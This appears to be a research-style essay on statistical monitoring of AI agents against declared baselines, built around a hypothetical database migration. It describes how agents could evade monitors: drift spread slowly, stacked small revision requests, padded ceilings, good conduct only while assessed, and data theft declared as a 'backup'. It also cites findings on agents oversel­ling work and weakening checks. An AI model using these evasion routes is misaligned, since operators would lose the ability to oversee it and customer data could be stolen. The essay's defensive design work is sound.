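Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some schedule of sabotage will always get past an adaptive chart. The saboteurs spread a constant expected number of bad answers over more and more steps, so their total effect stays the same while the shift within any one window shrinks towards zero. The proof requires enough saboteurs and limits how far they can move the group. Helm and colleagues also conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate genuine learning and detect every adversary.

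### What simple agents leave open

The proof assumes that healthy observations are independent and come from a single unchanging distribution, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge isn't true even of their own simulation. It also assumes that the damage depends on the number of bad answers, however slowly they arrive. This second assumption might fail if agents replaced bad answers with correct ones.

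The study's agents are much simpler than the migration agent. They look up answers and repeat them, without planning or using tools, and any agent can question any other. The saboteur follows a preset schedule and doesn't react to the monitor. The repeated trials used a fixed rule in place of the language model to save money. The monitor sees only answers, whereas an operator can inspect tool calls and query both databases. The study therefore shows how slow drift can escape detection, but it doesn't estimate how often a real agent's drift would.

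Larger simulations gave mixed results. In one with 100,000 agents, 100 saboteurs spread the planted phrase to 57% of the others, and the chart raised fewer alarms than in matched runs without sabotage. With a smaller pool of questions, one saboteur spread it to all the other agents, but in groups of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose to 1.4–1.8 times its normal level.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) proves something close to the conjecture for any monitor that decides from the scores alone. Suppose the operator accepts that an honest agent's off-plan rate may rise or fall by up to one percentage point per phase, and wants at most a 1% chance of a false alarm for every such pattern. If the honest part of the rate falls by one point per phase while the part due to misbehaviour rises by two, the total rises by one point per phase, as it could in an honest run. The scores follow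 the same pattern in both cases, so the monitor can't raise an alarm more than 1% of the time in either. This applies to both CUSUM and betting tests. In general, misbehaviour can grow at up to twice the tolerated speed without becoming detectable, however large it gets.

This is a worst-case result. If honest rates hardly ever rise in practice, a monitor that uses this fact may do better on average. The proof also covers only what can be inferred from the scores. A query to the old server that confirms the 900 oversized contracts can distinguish two runs with identical scores, and a good revision procedure would require that kind of evidence.

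### Does a declaration escape the trade-off?

A declaration does not automatically adjust to an agent's drift, because nobody re-estimates it from the run. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that gradually moved from low-risk to medium-risk tools without breaking a rule. A score whose reference kept updating from the agent's own behaviour peaked at 0.388 and fell to 0.270 by the end, although the drift continued. A score with a reference frozen before the drift rose, but took about 200 steps to reach the alarm level. The simulation contained no legitimate changes, so it did not test whether the frozen reference would cause false alarms.

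But drift can also enter the baseline when people approve revisions. Suppose the agent asks, before each of a task's eight phases, to raise the ceiling on off-plan calls by one percentage point, and gives a plausible reason each time. The operator approves every request, so the ceiling rises from 5% to 13%. The agent then makes off-plan calls at exactly the permitted rate.

A betting test against the current ceiling that limits false alarms to 1% will detect this in at most 1% of such runs. The alarm level on a Shewhart chart would also rise, from 8 off-plan calls per phase to 14.

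A test against the original ceiling does better. The last column of the table shows the wealth from a single bet that the rate is 10% instead of 5%. This wealth doubles after each off-plan call and is multiplied by 18/19 after every other call. The figures assume that each phase contains exactly the expected number of off-plan calls.

| Phase | Ceiling in force | Off-plan calls so far | Wealth against the original 5% |
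|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 7% | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 8% | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 9% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 20 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11% | 25.5 | 17 |
| 7 | 12% | 31.5 | 101 |
| 8 | 13% | 38 | 870 |

Wealth passes the alarm threshold of 100 at about call 350, 50 calls after the copying ends. An honest agent with eight well-founded revisions would produce the same figures, so the alarm should prompt a review of the whole series.

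A scoring guide could easily leave this comparison out. Under the guide from Jia and colleagues, a model judge compares each stretch of a run with the latest plan and looks for a justification of each departure. An agent that justified eight small changes and followed each new plan exactly could get full marks.

The US Congress faced a similar problem with the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Department of Defense to report large cost overruns. Until the defence act for fiscal year 2006, the threshold was 15% above the current cost estimate, and a programme could avoid a report by updating its estimate just before it reached the threshold. According to the Department of Defense, Congress added a second threshold of 30% above the original estimate to prevent this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* also lists a more serious category of breach, at 25% above the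 current estimate or 50% above the original.

A 15% limit on each increase in the migration's ceiling would flag the first two revisions, from 5% to 6% and from 6% to 7%. It would pass all the others, because each extra point is a smaller share of a higher ceiling. A limit of 30% above the original ceiling would flag the second revision and every later one.

It is hard to tell how much the second threshold helped. GAO (2011), the audit office of Congress, counted 74 breaches in 47 programmes since 1997. Breaches peaked in 2005 and 2006, among other years, but those peaks coincided with changes of administration as well as changes in the law. The second threshold also works only if nobody can reset the original estimate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reports that the F-22A fighter was more than 50% above its original estimate but was not counted as a breach, because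 Congress had allowed the current estimate to replace the original one.

### Failed assumptions and changed goals

Research on plan repair offers a way to decide which revisions an agent may request. In *Improving Plan Execution Robustness through Capability Aware Maintenance of Plans*, White, Tate and Rovatsos treat an intention as a goal together with a plan for reaching it. In their example, a truck is making a delivery when a road on its route floods. This invalidates an assumption behind the plan, so the truck looks for another route to the same destination before it gets stuck.

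Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues automate this kind of repair in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*. Each action has a declared effect, such as moving a robot from point 0 to point 1. The software compares this effect with the actual result. Once recent failures exceed a threshold, it updates the description of the action and patches the plan, for example by routing the robot to point 1 through point 3. It keeps the results in a fixed-length log, so occasional failures over a long period never trigger a repair. That is sensible for a patrol robot, but a declaration's history should keep everything, because the operator needs to see what accumulates slowly.

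The migration's goal is to have every customer record in the new database and nowhere else, with three applications using that database. The scanned contracts invalidate an assumption about batch sizes, so the agent needs another tool and more calls, but every checkpoint and prohibition can stay the same. A request to send a copy of the records to an outside analytics firm would change the goal. No fact about the databases could justify that change, so the operator should treat the request as a new task with its own declaration.

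If the old database turns out to contain 31,000 records instead of the expected 30,000, the final checkpoint has to change even though the goal has not. Writing the purpose beside each number, as in "all customer records, expected to be 30,000", makes this easier to see. A revision can also change the goal even when the reason given for it is true. The company's own backup server may really be full, but a backup to outside storage would still send customer data somewhere the operator has prohibited.

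### A revision procedure

For the migration, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The agent pauses the affected work. It names the line of the declaration it wants to change, the new value and the fact that makes the old value wrong.
2. The monitor checks that fact through its own accounts.
3. An approver other than the agent accepts, narrows or rejects the change.
4. The harness saves the new version beside the old ones, with the reason, the evidence, the approver's name and the call from which it applies.
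5. The monitor compares later calls with both the current declaration and the original.

Several commercial agent platforms already have parts of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a pattern they share, in which an agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

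Software or a person must be able to check the stated reason. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent waiting to issue an £80 refund under a limit of £100. If the customer's name changes or the limit falls to £90, the refund is still justified. If the limit falls to £50, or a colleague has already paid the refund, the paper's system blocks it. If the product turns out not to be defective, the agent has to plan again. The system stores the conditions behind each action and rechecks only those that a change affects. The agent's written explanation may help an auditor but can't authorise anything.

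In 210,000 tests covering 15 kinds of change, the system always produced the outcome its developers had specified. A simpler rule that replanned after every change discarded all 84,000 actions that were still valid. But the developers wrote the conditions by hand, so the tests don't show whether anyone would think of the right ones for a real migration.

Approved revisions should also expire. The system in *From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) records which version of a file or database each piece of evidence depends on. If that resource changes, the evidence becomes stale, and the system drops any revision of the task supported only by stale evidence. In the migration, the extra allowance for splitting contracts should end once all 900 contracts are in the new database. The ceiling in the eight-revision example reaches 13% partly because the increases never expire.

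The approver can be another model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer for OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate from the agent because an agent trained to complete tasks may treat an approval rule as one more obstacle. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace, and denied 90.3% of constructed cases in which the agent went too far, for example by weakening security. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intent behind a harmless-looking request. Eight requests for one percentage point would each look harmless, so the approver should see the original declaration and all earlier revisions along with the latest request.

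A human approver needs to be independent too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should oversee its approval. For the migration, this would rule out a project manager whose bonus depends on finishing by Friday.

A revision should apply only to calls made after its approval, and the monitor should carry its running sum or wealth forward. Resetting the sum at each revision would let an agent erase evidence by asking for a small change. The betting test remains valid for the ceilings in force because the operator sets each new ceiling before the outcomes it governs. It would no longer be valid if a revision could retroactively permit off-plan calls.

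### Delay and human attention

Suppose a person needs ten minutes to read the evidence for a revision and decide whether to approve it. Two revisions would lengthen the 133-minute migration to 153 minutes, past its declared limit of 150, so the clock should stop while the agent waits. Eight revisions would add 80 minutes. A company that runs fifty migrations a day would need about eight people to review the revisions if each migration had eight, or one person if each had one. Reading every log in full would take about twenty people.

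People also pay less attention as requests accumulate. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, while the wait for a review grew 3.5-fold. Approval rates for human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same period. This pattern fits the warning in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) that someone who would read five requests carefully will start approving by reflex when they get hundreds, though fewer comments don't prove that reviewers missed more faults.

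The operator should therefore require human approval only for the revisions that matter most. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and prohibiting some entirely. During the migration, code could approve a few extra record counts, and a reviewing model could decide whether to allow a new tool for splitting files. A person would decide on any increase in the number of customer records the agent may read. Nobody could lift the prohibitions during the run. Automatic approvals must still be recorded in the version history, which many teams may not keep. Only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited their agents' actions.

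Revisions are easiest to handle when the operator approves them before call 1. The original declaration could allow up to 15 diagnostic calls if the server's own log shows a dropped connection. The agent could then repair the network fault without waiting for approval, but making the same calls while the connection was working would still be off plan. Rehearsals are the best way to learn which conditional allowances are worth writing.

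## How declared baselines can be gamed

Strict revision rules stop an agent from loosening its declaration during the migration, but it can still ask for a loose one before the first call. A declarer can also list a harmful step as an ordinary one, behave well only while someone is checking, or put predictability ahead of doing the work properly. Each of these weaknesses has a partial remedy.

### The price of slack

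An agent that plans to misbehave has a reason to ask for a high limit on off-plan calls, but so does an honest agent, because a high limit protects it from false alarms. The operator therefore can't infer much about an agent's intentions from the request alone.

Slack delays detection even when the agent goes over the ceiling. If the off-plan rate rises to r and the declared ceiling is c, a CUSUM designed for that rise gains on average

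r × ln(r/c) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − c))

per call. For a rise to 25% against a 5% ceiling, the gain is 0.225, so a threshold of 10.6 gives a delay of about 10.6/0.225 = 47 calls. Against a 15% ceiling, the gain is only 0.034 and the delay is about 313 calls.

| Declared ceiling | Delay if the rate rises to 15% | Delay if the rate rises to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 151 calls | 47 calls |
| 10% | 866 | 115 |
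| 15% | No detection | 313 |
| 20% | No detection | 1,436 |

Suppose the agent starts drifting at call 151, when the full copy begins, and a quarter of its calls from then on are off-plan. With a 5% ceiling, the alarm goes off near the end of phase 4, after about 12 off-plan calls, but with a 15% ceiling the run ends before the alarm goes off.

If the declared ceiling is 15% off-plan calls, no valid test can detect a rise to 15%, because a run at that rate complies with the declaration. The agent could make 60 off-plan calls per migration, up from an average of 16 in the rehearsals, and the monitor would have no grounds for an alarm.

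The remedy is to set a separate ceiling for each kind of call, based on rehearsals rather than on the declarer's request.

Measurement still leaves some slack. One honest rehearsal had 44 off-plan calls (11%), and an operator who allows for such runs must give most runs far more room than they need. If nobody has rehearsed a task, the operator may have to rely mostly on the declarer's own account of its difficulty.

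### Surgeons who reported their own patients' risk

Heart surgeons in New York were in a similar position to an agent that describes its own task. According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), in 1989 New York became the first US state to require public reporting of heart surgery results. The state adjusted death rates for how ill the patients were, using information from the hospitals. If 3 of a surgeon's 100 patients die and the state expects 3 deaths, the result is average. If the hospital reports the same patients as more ill and the expected number rises to 4, the 3 deaths are 25% below expectation and the surgeon looks better than average.

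Reported illness then rose steeply. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2*, give these figures from an earlier study by Green and Wintfeld:

| Condition reported before bypass surgery | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina | 14.9% | 21.8% |
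| Low ejection fraction (a weakly pumping heart) | 18.9% | 22.2% |

Green and Wintfeld suspected that some hospitals were exaggerating illness to improve their scores. Other researchers replied that New York had changed several definitions, that hospitals had recorded too little illness in 1989, and that the figures later stabilised. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, note that the state published hospitals' death rates from December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates only from 1992. The rise in recorded illness therefore came before the state named surgeons, although hospitals already knew it was collecting the data.

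We can't tell how much of the increase was padding, but later checks found some hospitals that had overstated their patients' illnesses and some that had left out patients who died. Shahian and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually high rates of reported illness and comparing the list of cases with operating-room logs. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons audits 10% of the participants in its database each year and finds that 96–97% of the data are accurate.

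For the migration, the equivalent of the operating-room log is the database server's own record, which an auditor can use to check a claim about the size of the 900 contracts. This kind of audit works for facts that another system has recorded, but it doesn't help much with a claim such as "this table will be confusing", which is an ordinary reason for requesting slack.

### Scoring rules that reward accuracy

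Instead of policing padding, the operator could make it costly. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting what it believes. If S(p, q) is the expected score for reporting the probabilities p when the forecaster believes q, the rule is proper when

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every report other than q has a worse expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the negative of the surprise described earlier, is strictly proper.

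Suppose a declarer believes that 5% of calls will be off-plan. The table shows its expected score for three possible declarations:

| Declared rate | Score for an off-plan call | Score for any other call | Expected score over 400 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.010 | −95.9 |
| 5% | −3.00 | −0.051 | −79.4 |
| 15% | −1.90 | −0.163 | −99.7 |

Declaring an off-plan rate of 15% scores 20 points worse than declaring the honest rate, and declaring 1% scores about 16 points worse. The rule therefore discourages understating the rate as well as overstating it, which matters because an agent might understate its rate to get a job approved.

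The logarithmic score also gives sharp forecasts a higher score, if they are right. In the invented rehearsals, the off-plan rate was 6.0% in the copying phases and 2.8% elsewhere. A declarer who gives both rates scores about 1.2 points more per run, on average, than one who declares a flat 4%. This is a small incentive to give the extra detail, and in a single run chance will usually outweigh it.

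### Weitzman's bonus for honest targets

A different scheme rewards a declarer for choosing an ambitious target as well as for meeting it. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses a reform the Soviet Union began in 1971. Factory managers used to understate what they could produce, because a low target made the bonus easier to earn. Under the reform, planners proposed a target and a bonus, and the manager could choose a different target. The bonus depended on both the chosen target and the actual output.

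The scheme can be adapted to off-plan calls, where lower numbers are better. Suppose the operator proposes 20 off-plan calls and a reward of 100 points, and lets the agent declare another number:

- Each call by which the agent lowers the declared number adds β = 1 point, and each call by which it raises the number costs 1 point.
- Each call by which the run comes in under the declared number adds α = 0.7 points.
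- Each call by which the run exceeds the declared number costs γ = 1.3 points.

If the agent knows it will make 14 off-plan calls, declaring 14 earns it 100 + 6 = 106 points. Leaving the number at 20 earns 100 + 6 × 0.7 = 104.2, and declaring 10 earns 100 + 10 − 4 × 1.3 = 104.8. An honest declaration earns the most points whenever α < β < γ.

An agent doesn't know the exact number in advance, so its best declaration depends on the spread of likely results. Weitzman shows that a manager who maximises the expected bonus will choose the target so that

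P(target met) = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With the coefficients above, this is 0.3/0.6 = 50%, so the agent should declare its median, which was 13 or 14 calls in the 20 rehearsals. An operator who wants honest runs to meet the declared number 95% of the time can set α = 0.5 and γ = 10.5, which gives 9.5/10 = 95%. The agent should then declare at least 32, which 19 of the 20 rehearsals would have met. The operator can therefore choose how cautious the declaration should be without knowing how the agent's results vary. Weitzman notes that a manager who dislikes risk will declare more cautiously than the formula suggests.

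The Soviet incentive scheme is weaker when it is repeated, because managers have a reason to hold back if planners raise the target after a good year. Weitzman calls this the ratchet principle and thought the reform, by fixing the terms for five years, would lessen it but not remove it. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) extends the analysis to planners who adjust later targets according to past results. Grigoriadis writes in lecture notes that the scheme did not work in practice, because a good result led to a higher target in the next period.

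An operator who lowers the ceiling after every clean migration creates the same incentive. An agent that took future runs into account could make a few needless off-plan calls in each migration to keep the ceiling from dropping. Fixing the ceiling for a set number of migrations, for example the next 50, would reduce the incentive, but the operator would still have to run new rehearsals for a new model.

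#### What would reward an agent?

A factory manager can spend a bonus, but it is much less clear what one would mean to an AI agent. Telling an agent that it has earned 106 points may have no effect. If the model's parameters don't change after deployment, a score calculated at the end of one run can't influence the next unless someone uses it.

A developer could include the score for a model's forecasts in its training, which comes closest to the theory of proper scoring rules. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logarithmic score is the negative of a loss used to train current language models. But that training concerns predicting the next piece of text, which is a different task from forecasting one's own tool calls several hours ahead. An operator could also give more work to models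 with good scores, which selects for accuracy whether or not those models have preferences.

The third option, rewarding accurate declarations with looser supervision, would be a mistake because a dishonest agent would want that reward more than any other.

All these schemes also assume that the declarer cares mainly about its score. An agent that pads the ceiling to 15% loses 20 points, but it may value a copy of the customer records more than those points. Scoring is therefore better suited to improving careless declarations than to deterring an agent intent on stealing data.

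### Work made predictable instead of good

Most work on proper scoring rules also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out this assumption and notes that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent that forecasts its own conduct violates it.

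Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasts that influence the outcome merely because people hear them. They call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecaster announces it. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money based partly on that forecast.

A scoring rule can reward an inaccurate forecast when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a forecast of 30% makes the probability of a run exactly 30%, and each 10-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by 2 points in the same direction. An honest forecaster would announce 30% and expect a logarithmic score of −0.611. Announcing 25% instead would lower the true probability to 29% and raise the expected score to −0.606, even though the forecast would be 4 points too low.

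A question can also have several honest answers. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. The logarithmic score ranks 10% and 90% equally, and both above 60%, because they leave less uncertainty. It gives no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank probably survives.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the only honest forecast sometimes doesn't get the highest score. If there are just two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can make the error in the highest-scoring forecast as small as desired. Such rules are impractical, however, because the penalty for a given error has to vary enormously from one forecast to another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simple simulations with the quadratic score,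 which is a proper rule, errors above 5–10% were common.

The agent in the migration has far more influence than the newspaper, because it chooses the calls. Suppose it has declared a 5% off-plan rate and the network fails in phase 5. The twelve repair calls would score −36 in total, while twelve ordinary calls would score −0.6. An agent that only maximised its score would keep copying over the faulty connection. If it declared with certainty that it would send a copy to outside storage at call 120, and then did so, that call would get a perfect score of zero.

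#### Surgeons who avoided difficult patients

Doctors could also improve their published death rates by choosing healthier patients. New York and Pennsylvania both published results for bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere in the US from 1987 to 1994. After publication, surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Studies of only the patients who had surgery had found large improvements, but a surgeon can lower the death rate in that group by turning the sickest patients away. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the published results.

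Better risk adjustment may not be enough to stop doctors from avoiding high-risk patients. Shahian and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 500,000 bypass operations in which the hospitals with the highest-risk patients had 20% fewer deaths than expected. Avoiding such patients wouldn't have improved those hospitals' scores, but many doctors believed it would.

Massachusetts tried a more specific allowance. After the state began publishing results in 2003, the share of artery-opening procedures performed on patients in shock fell from 2.28% to 1.29% in two years. In late 2005, the state added a "compassionate use" category for patients in extreme condition, such as those in a coma. By 2007 the share in shock had risen to 1.7%, which suggests that doctors were again more willing to treat them.

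The allowance then had to be checked for misuse too. Expert reviewers confirmed only 91 of the 128 compassionate-use claims submitted in 2009, or 71%, and 78% in 2014. Some of the rejected claims may have been honest misreadings of the definition. But there was a strong incentive to use the category, because 69.8% of compassionate-use patients died, compared with 4.5% of the other patients in shock or with a severe type of heart attack.

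For the migration, this supports a conditional allowance for diagnostic calls, as long as the monitor checks every claim to it. The operator should also judge the work by its checkpoints rather than by how closely the agent followed its forecast. An agent that leaves out the 900 awkward contracts might have a tidy log, but it would fail the final comparison of the two databases. This remedy works only if somebody thinks of the right checkpoint. If no checkpoint covers the speed of the new database, an agent can leave the database slow and still match its declaration.

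#### Separating the forecast from the work

Several proposals change how the forecaster earns its score. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training a model to choose its forecast while treating the outcome probabilities as fixed, then repeating the process with the new probabilities. Under suitable conditions, this leads to honest forecasts, and the model doesn't pick among them to improve its score. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and used a model with audits to construct a simple class of rules that deters it.

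In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers an adviser who forecasts the results of different decisions. An adviser rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to steer the decision-maker towards whichever option is easiest to predict. Hudson proposes having several advisers compete, so that one can gain only if another loses. An easily predicted option then helps all of them equally, so none gains by steering towards it.

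None of this fully covers an agent that makes a forecast and then carries out the work. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) is one of the few studies of forecasters who can change the outcome after predicting it. For the migration, it is simpler to score a separate planner on the declaration's accuracy and give the acting agent no reward for matching it. Two copies of one model may not be separate enough, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

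### Harmful steps declared as ordinary ones

If an agent declares a "backup" to outside storage, carrying it out doesn't deviate from the declaration, so the tests described so far can't catch it. The operator has to check what the declared step does. International nuclear inspectors have a long-established procedure for this kind of check.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how countries with the relevant safeguards agreements declare their nuclear facilities and keep accounts of the material in each one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visit the facilities to verify those accounts. They aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting a violation involving the most sensitive material, a deliberate compromise between certainty and cost.

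The accounts rest on simple arithmetic. Los Alamos Science (1980) gives the equation as

materials balance = initial inventory + transfers in − transfers out − final inventory.

If the measurements were perfect and nothing was missing, the balance would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so a small loss can look like noise, and a thief could take a little in each accounting period. Nuclear accountants therefore use the same kind of running statistics as the migration's monitor. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compares sequential tests, including Page's test (CUSUM). *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (Burr and Hamada, 2013) compares testing the cumulative balance once a year with running Shewhart and CUSUM tests more often.

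The migration needs a slightly different balance, because stealing data leaves the original in place and a count of the old database would still show 30,000 records after the theft. The monitor should compare the number of records that leave each server with the number that arrive at permitted destinations. The operator expects the agent to read 31,500 records from the old database: 30,000 for the full copy, 500 for the test batch and 1,000 for inspection. If the server sends out 10,400 records in each of the three copying phases and only 10,000 arrive in the new database each time, 1,200 records are unaccounted for by the end of phase 6. The total read would be 32,700, which is within the declared limit of 35,000, so checking the limit alone would not reveal the theft.

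An honest agent's retries also produce a surplus, and rehearsals can show how large that surplus usually is. The same balance has to cover the new database, since an agent could make its extra copy from that database instead.

A declared backup can still get around this arithmetic. If the declaration lists outside storage as a destination, the missing records count as a permitted transfer and the balance returns to zero. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity* mentions that nuclear inspectors can also compare what the sender and the receiver recorded.

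That 2010 paper proposes estimating the fuel inside a reactor from the particles the reactor gives off, which would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's declarations. The equivalent for the migration is to find out who owns the storage account that received the backup. Even then, a person or a fixed rule has to decide that the owner shouldn't have the records.

### Good conduct only while observed

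An agent could also behave well during the rehearsals and then behave differently in the real run. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no assessment can rule this out by itself. If an adversary leaves a system's behaviour unchanged until the assessment ends, the assessor sees the same evidence as for an honest system, so any test that usually passes honest systems will pass this one just as often. A stricter test gives stronger evidence about conduct during the assessment, but it can't limit what the system does afterwards if nobody monitors it.

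The 20 rehearsals and the test batch in phase 3 are both assessments in this sense. Passing them doesn't justify switching the monitor off.

Singh also tested continued monitoring, using an attacker that knew the monitor's rule and could see its current statistic. Each series of 24 tasks averaged 12.00 violations without monitoring and 3.81 with a betting test that stopped the series permanently at the first alarm. The test raised no alarms in 48 series without an attack.

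Part of this improvement came from doing less work, because the monitored series ended after 12.21 tasks on average. At the original rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. Stopping early therefore seems to explain roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided, and a lower rate per task explains the rest.

Slack in the declared rate limits this remedy too. Singh's guarantee covers only violations above that rate, so it doesn't cover extra violations that fit between the honest rate and the declared one. If the honest off-plan rate is 4%, a declared ceiling of 5% leaves room for 4 extra calls per migration, and a ceiling of 15% leaves room for 44. The monitor also can't undo harm done before the alarm, and one call is enough to steal the records.

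Some checks, such as having a person read the whole log, are too expensive to apply to every run. The operator can choose runs at random so that the agent can't tell which logs a person will read. If reviewers read 10% of the logs and always recognise a theft, an agent has to steal records in 22 runs before the chance of catching it reaches 90%. That may be acceptable for minor overuse of resources, but it is far too slow for theft of customer data.

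### What current models have done

Agents do exceed their declared capabilities. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, software that reads an agent's list of declared skills, sends it test requests, and compares its answers with the tools it used. Red Hat found three kinds of mismatch:

- A weather agent answered a question about hiking trails, which its declaration did not cover, and called its weather tool to do so.
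- An agent politely refused a request outside its scope, but had already used tools that it never declared.
- An agent answered a question about current weather from memory, without calling the tool that its declaration implied.

The mismatches were most common when a request resembled the agent's declared work but wasn't part of it. Red Hat gives no rates, and none of the examples shows that an agent deliberately wrote a misleading declaration. Red Hat's software also relies partly on a language model judge, which may share the agent's weaknesses.

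Models also produce slack without any apparent motive. Claude Haiku 4.5 often granted unnecessary permissions in Noyan's tests, although it was only predicting what each task required. Forecasts err in both directions. GPT-5 overestimated its task times, but the models in another study underestimated their token use. An agent that wanted looser limits would have overestimated both, so poor forecasting seems the better explanation.

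The main reasons to expect agents to pad their declarations deliberately are their incentives and what people have done in comparable positions. Singh's experiments show that models can exploit gaps in monitoring when given that objective, but not that they do so unprompted.

An experiment could distinguish padding from bad forecasting. Researchers would ask the same model to declare ceilings for the same migrations, telling it half the time that it will do the work itself and half the time that another agent will. They would then compare both sets of ceilings with what honest rehearsals needed. Higher ceilings for its own work would suggest that the model was padding its declarations, though perhaps only to avoid false alarms. The researchers would also need to check whether it used the extra room, and for what.

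## Setting the alarm level and testing the monitor

A monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of honest runs is a minor nuisance to an operator running one migration. If a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, the same rate produces about 100 false alarms a day, and someone has to find the real misbehaviour among them.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 daily runs involve misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 60% of the bad runs and 1% of the honest ones. It then flags 120 of the 200 bad runs and 98 of the 9,800 honest ones, so 55% of its alarms are true. If only one run in 10,000 is bad and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, it raises an average of 0.6 true alarms and about 100 false ones a day, so about one alarm in 168 is true.

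In general, if π is the share of runs that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

odds that an alarm is true = π/(1 − π) × d/f.

A better monitor can improve only d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 60 here. If one run in 10,000 is bad, d/f has to be 9,999 for half the alarms to be true. At a 60% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.006%.

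### How common misbehaviour is

Some of the best public figures come from Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research organisation Transluce. A language model judged about 8,600 real programming sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. It looked for two behaviours:

- **Overselling:** the agent gives the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports.
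- **Monitor evasion:** the agent weakens a review or check on its own work without the user's permission. This counts even if the agent admits it or later restores the check.

A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production. A second model argued against every severe verdict before it became final.

| Sessions | Evasion, all cases | Evasion, severe | Overselling, all cases | Overselling, severe |
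|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 14.7% | 1.9% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A rate of 2% is therefore realistic for severe evasion in the public sessions. In Transluce's own sessions the rate was 0.0% of 3,671, which means at most one case. Even one case would make severe evasion about 70 times rarer there than in the public sessions. An operator who used either figure could badly misjudge how many alarms will be true.

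The public rate is also uncertain. Transluce reports that one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit review rules that agents could break. Without those cases, the rate would be a little over 1%. Many other sessions had no review process, so evasion was impossible in them. Nearly four-fifths of the public sessions checked for evasion came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer current.

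Transluce gives no error rate for its judge, which matters a lot for rare behaviour. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless sessions as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 1.9%. The judge also missed some severe behaviour, because it had trouble noticing when an agent had failed to do something.

The operator also has to decide which cases should trigger an alarm. At 14.7%, evasion would occur in 1,470 of 10,000 runs, but many of the milder cases resemble one in which an agent skipped an automatic check, apparently out of habit, and a person still had to approve the result. Theft of customer data is a different behaviour and presumably much rarer.

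### What laboratories publish about false alarms

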